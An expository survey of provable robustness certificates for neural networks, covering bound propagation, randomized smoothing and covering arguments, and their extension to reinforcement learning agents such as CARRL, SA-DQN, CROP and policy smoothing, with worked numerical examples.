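# Provable robustness for reinforcement learning policies, language models and image generators

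## What a robustness certificate is and how one is computed

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a model's input, within a stated set of changes, can push the model's behaviour past a stated limit. Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers and have since extended them to systems that act, read or write text, or produce images. The discovery of adversarial examples around 2013 motivated this work. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an adversarial example as an input x′ that is within a small distance ε of an ordinary input x but gets a different output from the model. In the standard illustration, a neural network recognizes a panda in a photograph, but labels it "gibbon" after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice.

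Defences without proofs have a poor record. The usual defence is to train the network on adversarial examples found by a known attack, and then measure how often that attack still works. This measurement can miss adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten "eight" on which a strong attack, with 200 search steps and 10 random restarts, failed to change a network's answer. An exhaustive search over the same small changes found one that made the network classify the image as a "two". A certificate would have to rule out every small change that alters the network's answer, including those that no attack has found.

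### The parts of a certificate

Every certificate starts from a perturbation set, the set of all changes the attacker may make. For images, it usually contains every change up to a given size, called the attacker's budget and written ε. Size can be measured as the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), the straight-line distance between the original and altered images over all pixels (the ℓ2 norm), or the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes (the ℓ0 count).

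Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a classifier F locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. A certification procedure is sound if it certifies only locally robust inputs, and complete if it certifies all of them. An incomplete procedure may withhold a certificate even when no adversarial example exists within ε. The certified radius at x is the largest ε for which the procedure can prove robustness there.

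A complete method decides exactly whether a network is robust. This problem is NP-complete for ordinary networks, so every known complete method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Li, Xie and Li (2020) report in *SoK*, a survey that covers results up to August 2022, that as a result a method can scale to large networks or give tight answers, but none so far does both.

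Soundness proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Li and colleagues cite work that used rounding errors to fool some complete verifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain how the yearly competition for such tools tightened its rules on this point. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample now has to meet the specification exactly to overrule another tool's proof. The organizers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

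A deterministic certificate guarantees that the property holds, provided the procedure is sound. Other certificates hold with a stated confidence, typically 99.9%, because the procedure estimates some quantity by random sampling and the sample may be unrepresentative. These are still worst-case guarantees, because only the procedure's sampling is random and the attacker may pick the worst change in the set. Probabilistic robustness is a weaker claim about the chance that behaviour survives a randomly drawn change.

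Some recent work also uses "certified" for guarantees about an average over future inputs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee about the attacks missed by language models that screen requests. It states that a shift in the mix of attacks can void the guarantee, and that the guarantee does not cover an attacker who adapts. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also acknowledges a gap between guarantees that hold on average and guarantees for each input.

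The usual summary figure is certified accuracy. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, define it as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the given budget. Clean accuracy is the share classified correctly, with or without a certificate. Small differences in certified accuracy may reflect only the random seed used to start training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares the largest gains reported in 11 papers with the spread among models that differ only in that seed. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the standard deviation across seeds exceeded the largest of those gains.

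### Bounding the network layer by layer

Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer to compute limits on its output that hold over the whole perturbation set. A network with two hidden neurons can illustrate the method. Both are ReLU neurons, a common type that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose the first neuron computes a = x₁ + x₂, the second computes b = x₁ − x₂, and the output is y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). A positive y means class A, and a negative y means class B. At the input (2, 1), a = 3 and b = 1, so y = 2 and the predicted class is A.

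Now suppose the attacker can change each input by up to 0.25. Then x₁ lies in [1.75, 2.25] and x₂ in [0.75, 1.25], so a lies in [2.5, 3.5] and b in [0.5, 1.5]. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. The output is at least 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and at most 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. It therefore cannot become negative, which completes the certificate. A real network requires the same arithmetic with more numbers, and Gowal and colleagues say this takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

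With a budget of 0.75, intervals no longer give a certificate. Here a lies in [1.5, 4.5] and b in [−0.5, 2.5], which ReLU cuts to [0, 2.5], so the lower limit on y is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. This limit is too pessimistic because a reaches its minimum when x₁ = 1.25 and b its maximum when x₁ = 2.75, and x₁ cannot be both at once. Intervals don't account for the inputs the two neurons share, and the resulting slack accumulates over many layers.

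Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs that the neurons share. When a neuron's sum z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, its output lies on or below the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). For the second neuron, this gives ReLU(b) ≤ (5/6)(b + 0.5). The first neuron's sum a is always positive, so ReLU(a) = a and y ≥ a − (5/6)(b + 0.5). In terms of the inputs, the right-hand side is x₁/6 + 11x₂/6 − 5/12. Its smallest value is 0.25, at x₁ = 1.25 and x₂ = 0.25, so the certificate now holds at the larger budget.

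Branch and bound removes the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases. If b ≥ 0, both neurons are active and y = a − b = 2x₂, which is at least 0.5. If b < 0, the second neuron outputs zero and y = a, which is at least 1.5. The true minimum is therefore 0.5. A large network has many neurons whose sign is uncertain, and each split doubles the number of cases. A practical verifier therefore computes a quick bound for each case first and splits a case further only if its bound is inconclusive.

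Earlier tools bounded each case by solving a linear program, a slow general-purpose optimization. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) instead uses extra adjustable parameters to build the condition of a split (such as b ≥ 0) directly into bound propagation, which made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster. This algorithm is the core of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that also tunes its relaxations by gradient ascent and runs on graphics processors. The verifier won the competition in 2021 and again in 2026, when there were thirteen tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, the architectures it supports include convolutional networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, the design behind current language models.

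A verifier that supports an architecture may still be unable to handle large networks of that type. Li and colleagues put the limit of complete verification as of 2022 at about 100,000 neurons for networks trained to be easy to certify, and at about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers for others. Gowal and colleagues used such training to keep plain intervals narrow. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they cut the share of images without a certificate from about 78% to 68% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 of the brightness range. By August 2022, the best certified accuracy in Li and colleagues' table for the same dataset and budget was 40%.

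### Adding noise and counting answers

Randomized smoothing needs no view inside the network at all. Take any classifier f, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and let g(x) be the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns the top class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g keeps its answer under every change whose ℓ2 length is below

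R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the distribution lies below that value. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

An attacker who moves x by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that f gives the top class on a share p of the original cloud, so the proof assumes the least favourable f consistent with this. That f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and gives a different class to everything beyond it. After the shift, the share of the cloud that still gets the top class is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.4 leaves the top class with about 68% of the votes, and one of length 0.64 leaves it with half. Because the least favourable f might be the real one, nobody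 can derive a larger radius from p alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network either. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to bound p from below, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, this took 110 seconds per image on 2019 hardware. The certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 (clean accuracy 67%) and 12% at radius 3 (clean accuracy 44%). For scale, a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

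No other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures at the time. The guarantee applies to g, not f, so whoever deploys the system must run the noisy vote on every query. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but destroys detail that f needs.

### Counting the views an attacker can reach

Covering arguments apply when an attacker can change only a few parts of an input, but can change them into anything. The defender cuts the input into separate pieces, runs the classifier on each piece alone, and takes the most common answer. If the attacker can change k parts, at most k pieces are affected, so at most k votes can change. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and can give one to a rival, so a lead of more than 2k survives any such attack. With 25 pieces and k = 3, a result of 16 to 9 is safe because the attacker can at most narrow it to 13 to 12.

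The pieces may also overlap, as long as the certificate accounts for how many of them each attack can reach. Levine and Feizi did this for an attacker who covers a square of m × m pixels, as a sticker on a road sign would. They used vertical bands s pixels wide, one starting at each column of the image, so the square touches m + s − 1 bands. The prediction is certified if the top class leads every other class by at least 2(m + s − 1) votes, or one more where the tie-break favours the other class. On an image 32 pixels wide, a 5-pixel square can reach 8 of the 32 4-pixel bands, so the required lead is 16. The certificate is deterministic because the model can run on every band. For 5 × 5 squares on CIFAR-10, they reached 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy. For 42 × 42 squares on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%.

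Bands are a poor choice when the attacked pixels may lie anywhere. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) instead uses small random sets of pixels as views. If each view keeps 45 of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and the attacker controls five, about 74% of views contain none of the five. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ possible views, so the defender must sample them, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

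### What changes outside image classification

All three methods, as described so far, prove that one label stays the same for one input of fixed size. Other systems do not assign a single label to a single fixed-size input.

A policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, by which a reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a video frame or a sensor reading, and after acting it receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Many policies use Q-values, a network's estimates of the future reward from taking each action in the current state. Certifying a policy is difficult because, as Anderson and colleagues note, decisions based on a model can change the environment the model then has to deal with. If an attack changes a vehicle's steering at one moment, every later camera frame changes too, and certificates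 computed along the original route no longer apply. One can certify each action separately, or certify the reward of a whole episode, as policy smoothing does.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token can't be altered slightly, as a pixel can. The network represents each token as a vector of numbers called an embedding. Noise or intervals can be applied to embeddings, but most points near an embedding correspond to no token. Inserting one word at the start of a sentence also shifts every later token, so a position-by-position comparison finds almost everything changed. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, counts the insertion as only one or a few changes. With this measure, random deletion of tokens can replace Gaussian noise, and a filter can inspect shortened copies of a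 prompt, as in erase-and-check.

Image generators have no label to hold constant, so certifying one requires choosing which property of its output should be preserved. A generator produces a picture from a latent input, a vector that is often random, and almost any change to that vector slightly alters some pixel. Networks that restore damaged pictures require the same choice. Mangal and colleagues observe that the definition of robustness for continuous outputs varies with the application. It may be a limit on how far the output moves, which center smoothing certifies, or a property that every picture generated from a range of latent inputs must have.

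### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the chosen perturbation set. Rotating a picture changes many pixels by a lot while leaving the object recognizable to people, and a norm budget will rarely cover such a change. A guarantee in one norm can also be much weaker in another. An ℓ2 radius r guarantees only r/√d in the ℓ∞ norm, where d is the number of input values. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the radius of 0.64 from the example above becomes about 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step in 255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that high certified accuracy on a test set does not carry over to inputs from a strongly shifted distribution.

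Certificates also don't show whether an input has already been attacked. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their case that certified robustness does not yet imply security on this point. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different class, though papers in the field often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The bound holds even when the current class is wrong, so an attacker who pushes an image far enough into the wrong class obtains a certificate for the wrong answer. Their extreme case is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 on every input. With σ = 0.5, it would get a radius of about 0.34 everywhere, even though its output does not depend on the image. They add that a published radius helps attackers by showing them where not to search, and they would show certificates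 only to people with trusted access. They also worry about "security theater", in which a guarantee leads its users to drop other safeguards.

Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had argued for certificates in response to a sceptical view of their own field, in which practitioners deploy vulnerable models anyway and few adopt certified defences. They grant that real attackers need not stay within a norm budget, but they treat robustness to such small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They hold that only proofs can end the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence. They also dispute that certifiable models must be less accurate, because in theory there is no trade-off if inputs of different classes lie far enough apart. The measured accuracies above show that practice was far from this theoretical result.

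The objection about attacked inputs is correct, but it matters less when the assumed attack budget is realistic. If an input's certified radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the original input also lies within that radius. The model would have given it the same answer, so the system doesn't need to detect whether an attack occurred. Mangal and colleagues describe this use, in which the system checks each input on arrival and declines to answer when the check fails. The check doesn't correct answers that were wrong before any attack, and its guarantee depends on the attacker staying within the assumed budget.

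Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the budget. But they argue that partial protection isn't always a gain, because a deployer who hears the word "guarantee" may not investigate further. They draw a parallel with differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can end up being used as advertising.

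## Certifying single actions of collision-avoidance and Atari agents

A classifier can decline to answer when it fails a robustness check, but a robot in traffic has to act at every step, and a warning that its next action may be wrong doesn't identify a better one. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) address this problem in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CARRL, a method they first presented in 2019. CARRL uses bound propagation to choose the action, whereas earlier methods only checked a decision the network had already made.

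### Choosing the action with the best worst case

CARRL is added to a trained Q-network, which maps each observation to one Q-value per available action. An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. If an attacker or a faulty sensor has shifted the observation by at most ε, the true state lies within ε of it. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all those possible states and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

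Suppose action A has a Q-value of 10 at the observed state and action B has 9, so an ordinary agent picks A. Across all the states the agent might actually be in, A's Q-value ranges from 4 to 12 and B's from 7 to 10. CARRL picks B, because B's Q-value is at least 7 and A's might be only 4. CARRL can't certify that one action is always best, because A is better in some of the possible states and B in others. It instead certifies a limit on how much the agent can lose by not knowing the true state. No action has a Q-value above 12 and B's is at least 7, so B falls short of the best action by at most 5.

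The lower limit comes from linear relaxation. For each action, the relaxation gives a linear function w·s + c of the state s that never exceeds the Q-value within the set. If input i can be wrong by up to εᵢ, the smallest value of that function is

w·s + c − (ε₁|w₁| + … + εₙ|wₙ|),

where s is now the observed state. Separate budgets matter in robotics, because one network may read positions, speeds and angles on different scales. Some inputs, such as the agent's own goal, may have a budget of zero. In the collision-avoidance tests, the extra arithmetic raised the time per decision from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds on a desktop processor.

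In those tests, a simulated agent moves at 1 metre per second towards a goal and must avoid one other agent. It chooses among 11 changes of heading, ranging from −30 to 30 degrees. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The attacker could alter only the other agent's measured position. Without CARRL, larger alterations caused more collisions. When Everett and colleagues raised the ε that CARRL assumes, collisions fell under both deliberate attack and random noise. Reward rose until the assumed ε reached about 0.1 and dropped considerably beyond about 0.2. At an ε of 2.0, the agent ran away from the other agent and didn't reach its goal.

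Part of this excessive caution comes from loose bounds. For one large ε, the lowest Q-value found by sampling for an action was 0.3, while the computed lower bound was 0.16. A very cautious agent also moves into situations far from those in its training, where the network's Q-values are unreliable. Tighter bounds would have changed little at small ε. When Everett and colleagues replaced their bound with a slower, tighter linear program, the two methods chose the same action more than 99% of the time for ε below 0.1.

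In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. An attack of size 0.075 cut the average reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with an assumed ε of 0.1 restored it to 200. In the video game Pong, the attacker moved the ball on the screen down by up to 7 pixels. CARRL could find the worst Q-value exactly, without using bounds, by running the network once for every possible ball position. Reward peaked when the assumed shift roughly matched the real one.

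These measurements probably overstate how well CARRL withstands attack. In the collision and pole-balancing tests, the attack took a single gradient step and was designed for an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value. An attacker who knew CARRL's rule for choosing actions might do more damage. The certificate also holds against such an attacker if the Q-values are correct.

### An attacker who changes only what the agent observes

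Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formally model this kind of attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a true state s. The attacker picks a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), and the agent chooses its action from ν(s). The environment then computes the reward and the next state from s and that action. For example, a wrong GPS reading doesn't change a car's position, but it may cause the car to turn into a wall.

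The analysis assumes that the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. If the agent's policy is also fixed, finding the most damaging rule is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's reward is the agent's loss. Finding the best policy is harder because the attacker adapts to whichever policy the agent uses.

In ordinary reinforcement learning problems of this kind, some policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that an attacker can make this untrue. The example has three states in a circle, and at each step the agent either stays or moves to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and 1 for each step it stays in state 2 or state 3. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, so earning 1 at every step forever gives a total of 100. Without an attacker, the agent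 gets 100 from any start by moving when it is in state 1 and staying when it is in state 2 or 3.

Suppose the attacker can show the agent any of the three states. In state 1 the attacker shows state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3 the attacker shows state 1, so the agent moves on and earns nothing. The total falls to zero from every start. An agent that always stays is immune to this attack and gets 100 from states 2 and 3, but zero from state 1. An agent that tosses a coin at every step is also immune and gets 50 from every start. To get 100 from state 2, an agent must stay whatever it observes, so it must also stay in state 1 and earn nothing there. Therefore no policy can be best from all three starts. The proof covers policies that use only the current observation, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether policies with memory could do better.

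### Training a network whose actions can be certified

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the strongest attacker can reduce an agent's reward by at most a constant times the largest change the attacker can cause in the agent's action probabilities. If a reward one step later counts for 0.99 as much, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while no agent can collect more than 100 times that reward in total. The limit is therefore informative only if the probabilities change by about 1% or less. In practice, it is useful as a reason to train agents whose actions stay the same under attack.

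For a Q-network, they do this by adding a penalty to the training objective. The resulting method is called SA-DQN, after "deep Q-network". For each training state s with best action a\*, the penalty is the larger of −c and

max [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a\*)], over all s′ in B(s) and all a other than a\*,

where c is a small positive constant. The maximum is positive if some permitted observation gives another action a higher Q-value than a\*. Once a\* leads by at least c everywhere, the penalty stops falling.

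The exact maximum takes too long to compute, so training uses an upper bound from bound propagation. If this upper bound is below zero, the action provably can't change, so lowering the bound in training also makes the network easier to certify. The bound applies directly to the difference between two Q-values, because their separate ranges can overlap even when one is higher in every state.

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN on four Atari games, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255, or one step of brightness. Ordinary agents had no certified actions and scored far worse under attack. In Pong, their score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The table compares agents trained with the same penalty, computed either from network bounds or by an attack search. Rewards are averages over 50 episodes, and the attack used 10 gradient steps.

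| Game | Actions certified, trained with bounds | Reward without / under attack, trained with bounds | Actions certified, trained with attacks | Reward without / under attack, trained with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 / 21.0 | 0% | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 / 30.0 | 0% | 33.9 / 23.7 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 / 1,232 | 0% | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 / 44,732 | 0% | 34,032 / 20,402 |

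In Pong, both agents kept a perfect score under attack, but only the agent trained with bounds had any certified actions. The other agent may be just as robust, but these results can't establish that. In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions had no certificate, but neither the attack nor a stronger one with 50 steps lowered the reward, so the uncertified actions may also be robust. Certification came with a lower score in Freeway, where the certified agent scored 30.0 without an attack and an ordinary agent scored 34.0.

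### A radius from averaged Q-values

CARRL and SA-DQN compute their bounds from the network's weights. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses randomized smoothing instead. Its agent adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of its observation, averages each action's Q-value over those copies, and takes the action with the highest average.

The smoothing formula for classifiers uses the share of votes for a class, which lies between 0 and 1. Q-values have no such fixed range, so Wu and colleagues rescale them. If the network's outputs lie between V_min and V_max, an average Q-value of Q becomes q = (Q − V_min)/(V_max − V_min). Let q₁ be the rescaled value of the best action and q₂ that of the runner-up. The agent then keeps its action under every change to the observation whose ℓ2 length is below

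r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

Moving the observation by a distance d changes σΦ⁻¹(q) by at most d for any action. The best action can therefore lose at most d and the runner-up can gain at most d, so their order can't reverse until 2d reaches the gap between them. Suppose the averages are 10 and 9, the outputs run from 0 to 12, and σ is 0.5. The rescaled values are 0.83 and 0.75, Φ⁻¹ turns them into about 0.97 and 0.67, and the radius is 0.25 × 0.29, or about 0.07. A larger σ multiplies the gap by more but also blurs the differences between actions, so the best σ depends on the game.

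Nobody knows the range of a network's outputs in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a finite set of states and clip any output that falls outside. The theorem still holds for the clipped network, even if the estimate misses some extreme values. Because they estimate the averages by sampling, the risk of at least one false certificate grows with the length of the episode.

The comparison covered nine training methods, mainly on Freeway and Pong. Freeway agents tolerated noise as large as σ = 1.0. RadialRL, which trains against an upper bound on the loss under attack, had the largest certified radii in that game. In Pong, nearly all methods needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03, and SA-DQN trained with bounds did best. The radius also rose and fell periodically as the ball moved.

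Such small noise levels limit what smoothing can prove in Pong. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 has an ℓ2 length of 0.33. With σ = 0.03, even rescaled Q-values of 0.999 and 0.001 would give a radius of only 0.09. Smoothing at this noise level therefore can't certify actions against this attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues used network bounds to certify every action of their Pong agent against it.

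### From single actions to a whole episode

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attack can't change the agent's actions, so the reward is the same as without the attack. Zhang and colleagues guaranteed the reward of their Pong test episodes this way, but only for the starting conditions they tested.

A single uncertified step breaks this argument, because the later certificates apply only along the original route. Finding the worst reward then requires following every sequence of actions the attacker could force. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ sequences. At BankHeist's certified share, a 1,000-step episode would have 16 uncertified steps, giving 65,536 sequences if each step had two possible actions. At RoadRunner's share, it would have 525 uncertified steps and about 10¹⁵⁸ sequences. Both counts would be higher if the new routes had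 more uncertified steps than the original.

Random sensor errors cause a similar problem. For a sensor with Gaussian errors, Everett and colleagues suggest setting CARRL's ε to two standard deviations, which covers the true value about 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that 100 successive readings all stay within that range is below 1%.

Wu and colleagues developed an algorithm for searching over action sequences. They first generalize the radius by computing one for each k, below which the agent must choose one of its k best actions. These radii determine which actions an attacker with a given budget could force in each state. The algorithm follows every such action to the end of the episode, and the lowest total reward it finds is the guaranteed minimum for that budget. It then raises the budget to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and explores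 the new branches. To save computation, it discards branches that cannot lower the minimum and stores earlier results.

The search requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Some simulators meet this requirement, but few real driving environments do. Over a wide range of budgets, the guaranteed reward equalled the reward agents earned under attack, so no method could have guaranteed more at those budgets. In Pong, the search gave a guarantee above zero only for small σ and small budgets. Agents trained with different methods sometimes earned the same reward under attack but had very different guarantees.

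*CROP* also includes a method that avoids the search and takes less compute. The agent adds noise to its observation once per step, and the proof treats the noise of all H steps as a single long vector. An attacker who can change each observation by at most ε can shift that vector by at most ε√H. The median reward under attack is then at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the reward without attack. For ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and H = 100, this is the 16th percentile. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses every change in advance, but a real attacker could react to the effects of earlier noise. Policy smoothing, the subject of the next section, extends the guarantee to attackers who react.

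### When the Q-values are wrong

CARRL's guarantee assumes that the network's Q-values are exactly right, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't achieve this. If every Q-value may be wrong by up to α, the possible loss grows by 2α. In the example with actions A and B, an α of 1 would raise the possible loss from 5 to 7. The choice of action would stay the same. Everett and colleagues describe convergence of training as a major open problem, so any value of α is an assumption.

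Even a correct Q-value predicts the agent's return only if the agent acts optimally from the next step onwards, and an attacker may keep corrupting its observations. The possible losses then add up, so three steps that each allow a loss of 5 allow a loss of 15 in total, more than the highest Q-value in the example. Everett and colleagues list attackers who plan several steps ahead as a problem for future work.

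Certificates that an action won't change, as in SA-DQN and CROP, hold even if the Q-values are wrong or the policy is bad. In the three-state example, the agent that always stays would have a certificate in every state at any budget, but it earns nothing from state 1. Cullen and colleagues' classifier that ignores its input has the same defect. A certified share therefore means little without the reward the agent earns when nobody attacks it.

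Verification software has improved since these experiments. CARRL used Fast-Lin, a 2018 method that bounds each uncertain neuron with two parallel lines. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, could probably certify some of the RoadRunner actions that the quicker bounds left undecided. But its branch-and-bound search takes time, which matters for a robot that must act within milliseconds. Tighter bounds also don't correct errors in the Q-values. Certifying a controller together with the system it controls, as CAROL does, addresses that problem more directly.

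## Certifying the total reward of an episode by policy smoothing

An agent can often take a wrong action without losing any reward. In Pong, it can move its paddle the wrong way while the ball is travelling away and still win the point. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore certifies the total reward of an episode rather than each action.

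Policy smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each observation before passing it to the policy. Unlike a smoothed image classifier, the agent draws noise only once per step, so it runs about as fast as it would without smoothing.

The budget B limits the combined ℓ2 norm of the attacker's changes over an episode, so their squared norms sum to at most B². The attacker may spread the changes evenly or concentrate them on a few critical steps, and may react to everything that has happened so far. The environment may be random and only partly observable, and the actions may be continuous.

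### Why the standard proof fails

The standard smoothing proof compares the distribution of noisy inputs with the same distribution shifted by the attacker's change. The proof also works for a whole episode if the attacker fixes every change in advance, as CROP's reward bound assumes. Wu and colleagues, who developed CROP, describe that bound as relatively loose.

The proof fails if the attacker reacts to earlier noise. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent observes one number at each. After the first step, the agent's action reveals whether the noise was positive or negative. The attacker raises the second number if the noise was positive and lowers it if negative. Without an attack, the pairs of noisy numbers form a round cloud. This attack moves half of the cloud up and the other half down, so the result is no longer a shifted copy of the original.

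### Moving the whole budget to the first step

The standard proof for smoothing uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two probability distributions apart. The lemma identifies the worst case, which has a flat boundary when the attack only shifts the noise distribution. If the attacker reacts during the episode, the boundary can be very complicated, so Kumar and colleagues prove an adaptive version of the lemma that does not require computing the boundary.

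They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two changes, one that leaves the agent with a 60% chance of winning and one that leaves it with 70%. The agent's overall chance is then 65%, so the attacker does better by always making the first change. The same argument applies at every step, so for any random attacker there is a deterministic one that does at least as much damage. They can also assume that the attacker spends the whole budget, because enlarging the final change never helps the agent in the worst case.

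The next part of the proof works backwards from the end of the episode and merges the last two changes into one. The noise at both steps is Gaussian and spreads equally in all directions, so the worst-case probability depends only on the combined length of the two changes, not on their direction or how the attacker divides the budget between them. For example, changes of length 0.6 and 0.8 have a combined length of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so a single change of length 1 at the earlier step gives the same worst-case probability. Repeating this merger moves the whole budget into one coordinate of the first observation.

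What remains is a single Gaussian number shifted by B. If the agent achieves some result with probability at least p under noise alone, it achieves that result under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Suppose an agent wins a game with probability 0.95 under noise. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. If B equals σ, the guaranteed win rate is Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. If B is twice σ, the guaranteed rate is Φ(−0.355), or about 0.36. These rates are averages over the noise and the randomness of the game, so the agent may still lose any particular episode.

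Using the whole perturbation budget on the first observation would be a poor attack in most real games, and is the worst case only for the least favourable game. Kumar and colleagues construct such a game. It lasts one step, and the agent receives a reward if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold, which happens with probability p. An attacker who raises that coordinate by B reduces the probability to exactly the guaranteed value, so nobody can prove a better bound from p alone without assumptions about the game or the policy.

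### From sampled episodes to a guaranteed mean

The probability p has to come from test runs. Kumar and colleagues play 10,000 episodes with noise and no attacker, and record what share of them earn at least x, for every reward level x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in all these shares at once. With m episodes and confidence 1 − α, none of them is off by more than

√(ln(2/α) / 2m).

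For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.014.

Bounds on these shares also give a bound on the mean reward. Suppose an episode can earn 0, 100 or 200. In the test runs, 97% of episodes earn at least 100 and 80% earn 200, so the mean is 97 + 80 = 177. Subtracting the margin lowers the two shares to about 95.6% and 78.6%. When B equals σ, the formula lowers them further to about 76% and 42%, so the mean reward under attack is guaranteed to be at least about 76 + 42 = 118. With more reward levels, the sum has more terms.

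Even a margin of 0.014 weakens the guarantee considerably when the agent almost always succeeds. If it wins all 10,000 test episodes, subtracting the margin leaves p at 0.986, and the guaranteed win rate at B = 2σ is only 0.58. In Cartpole, the pole-balancing task with a maximum reward of 200, Kumar and colleagues estimate each of the 200 shares separately, using the Clopper-Pearson method, which is more precise for shares close to one. They give each estimate a confidence of 99.975%, so that all 200 hold at once with 95% confidence. If the agent won every episode, this would raise the guarantee at B = 2σ from 0.58 to about 0.87. In their experiments, it improved the Cartpole certificates only slightly.

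The test episodes must also resemble the ones the agent will face in use. If the real environment differs from the simulator, the measured shares no longer apply, even without an attacker.

### Four games and a budget-saving attack

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on Cartpole, Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car, using agents trained with the same kind of noise as the smoothing. They shortened Pong to a single round, which typically lasts about 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and they ended Freeway after 250 steps. In Mountain Car, a car must build up momentum to climb a hill within 999 steps. The agent chooses its acceleration from a continuous range, so certificates that an action stays exactly the same don't apply.

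The Atari games repeated some of the agent's actions at random. Without this randomness, an agent could memorize a winning sequence and ignore its observations, which would make it trivially immune to attack.

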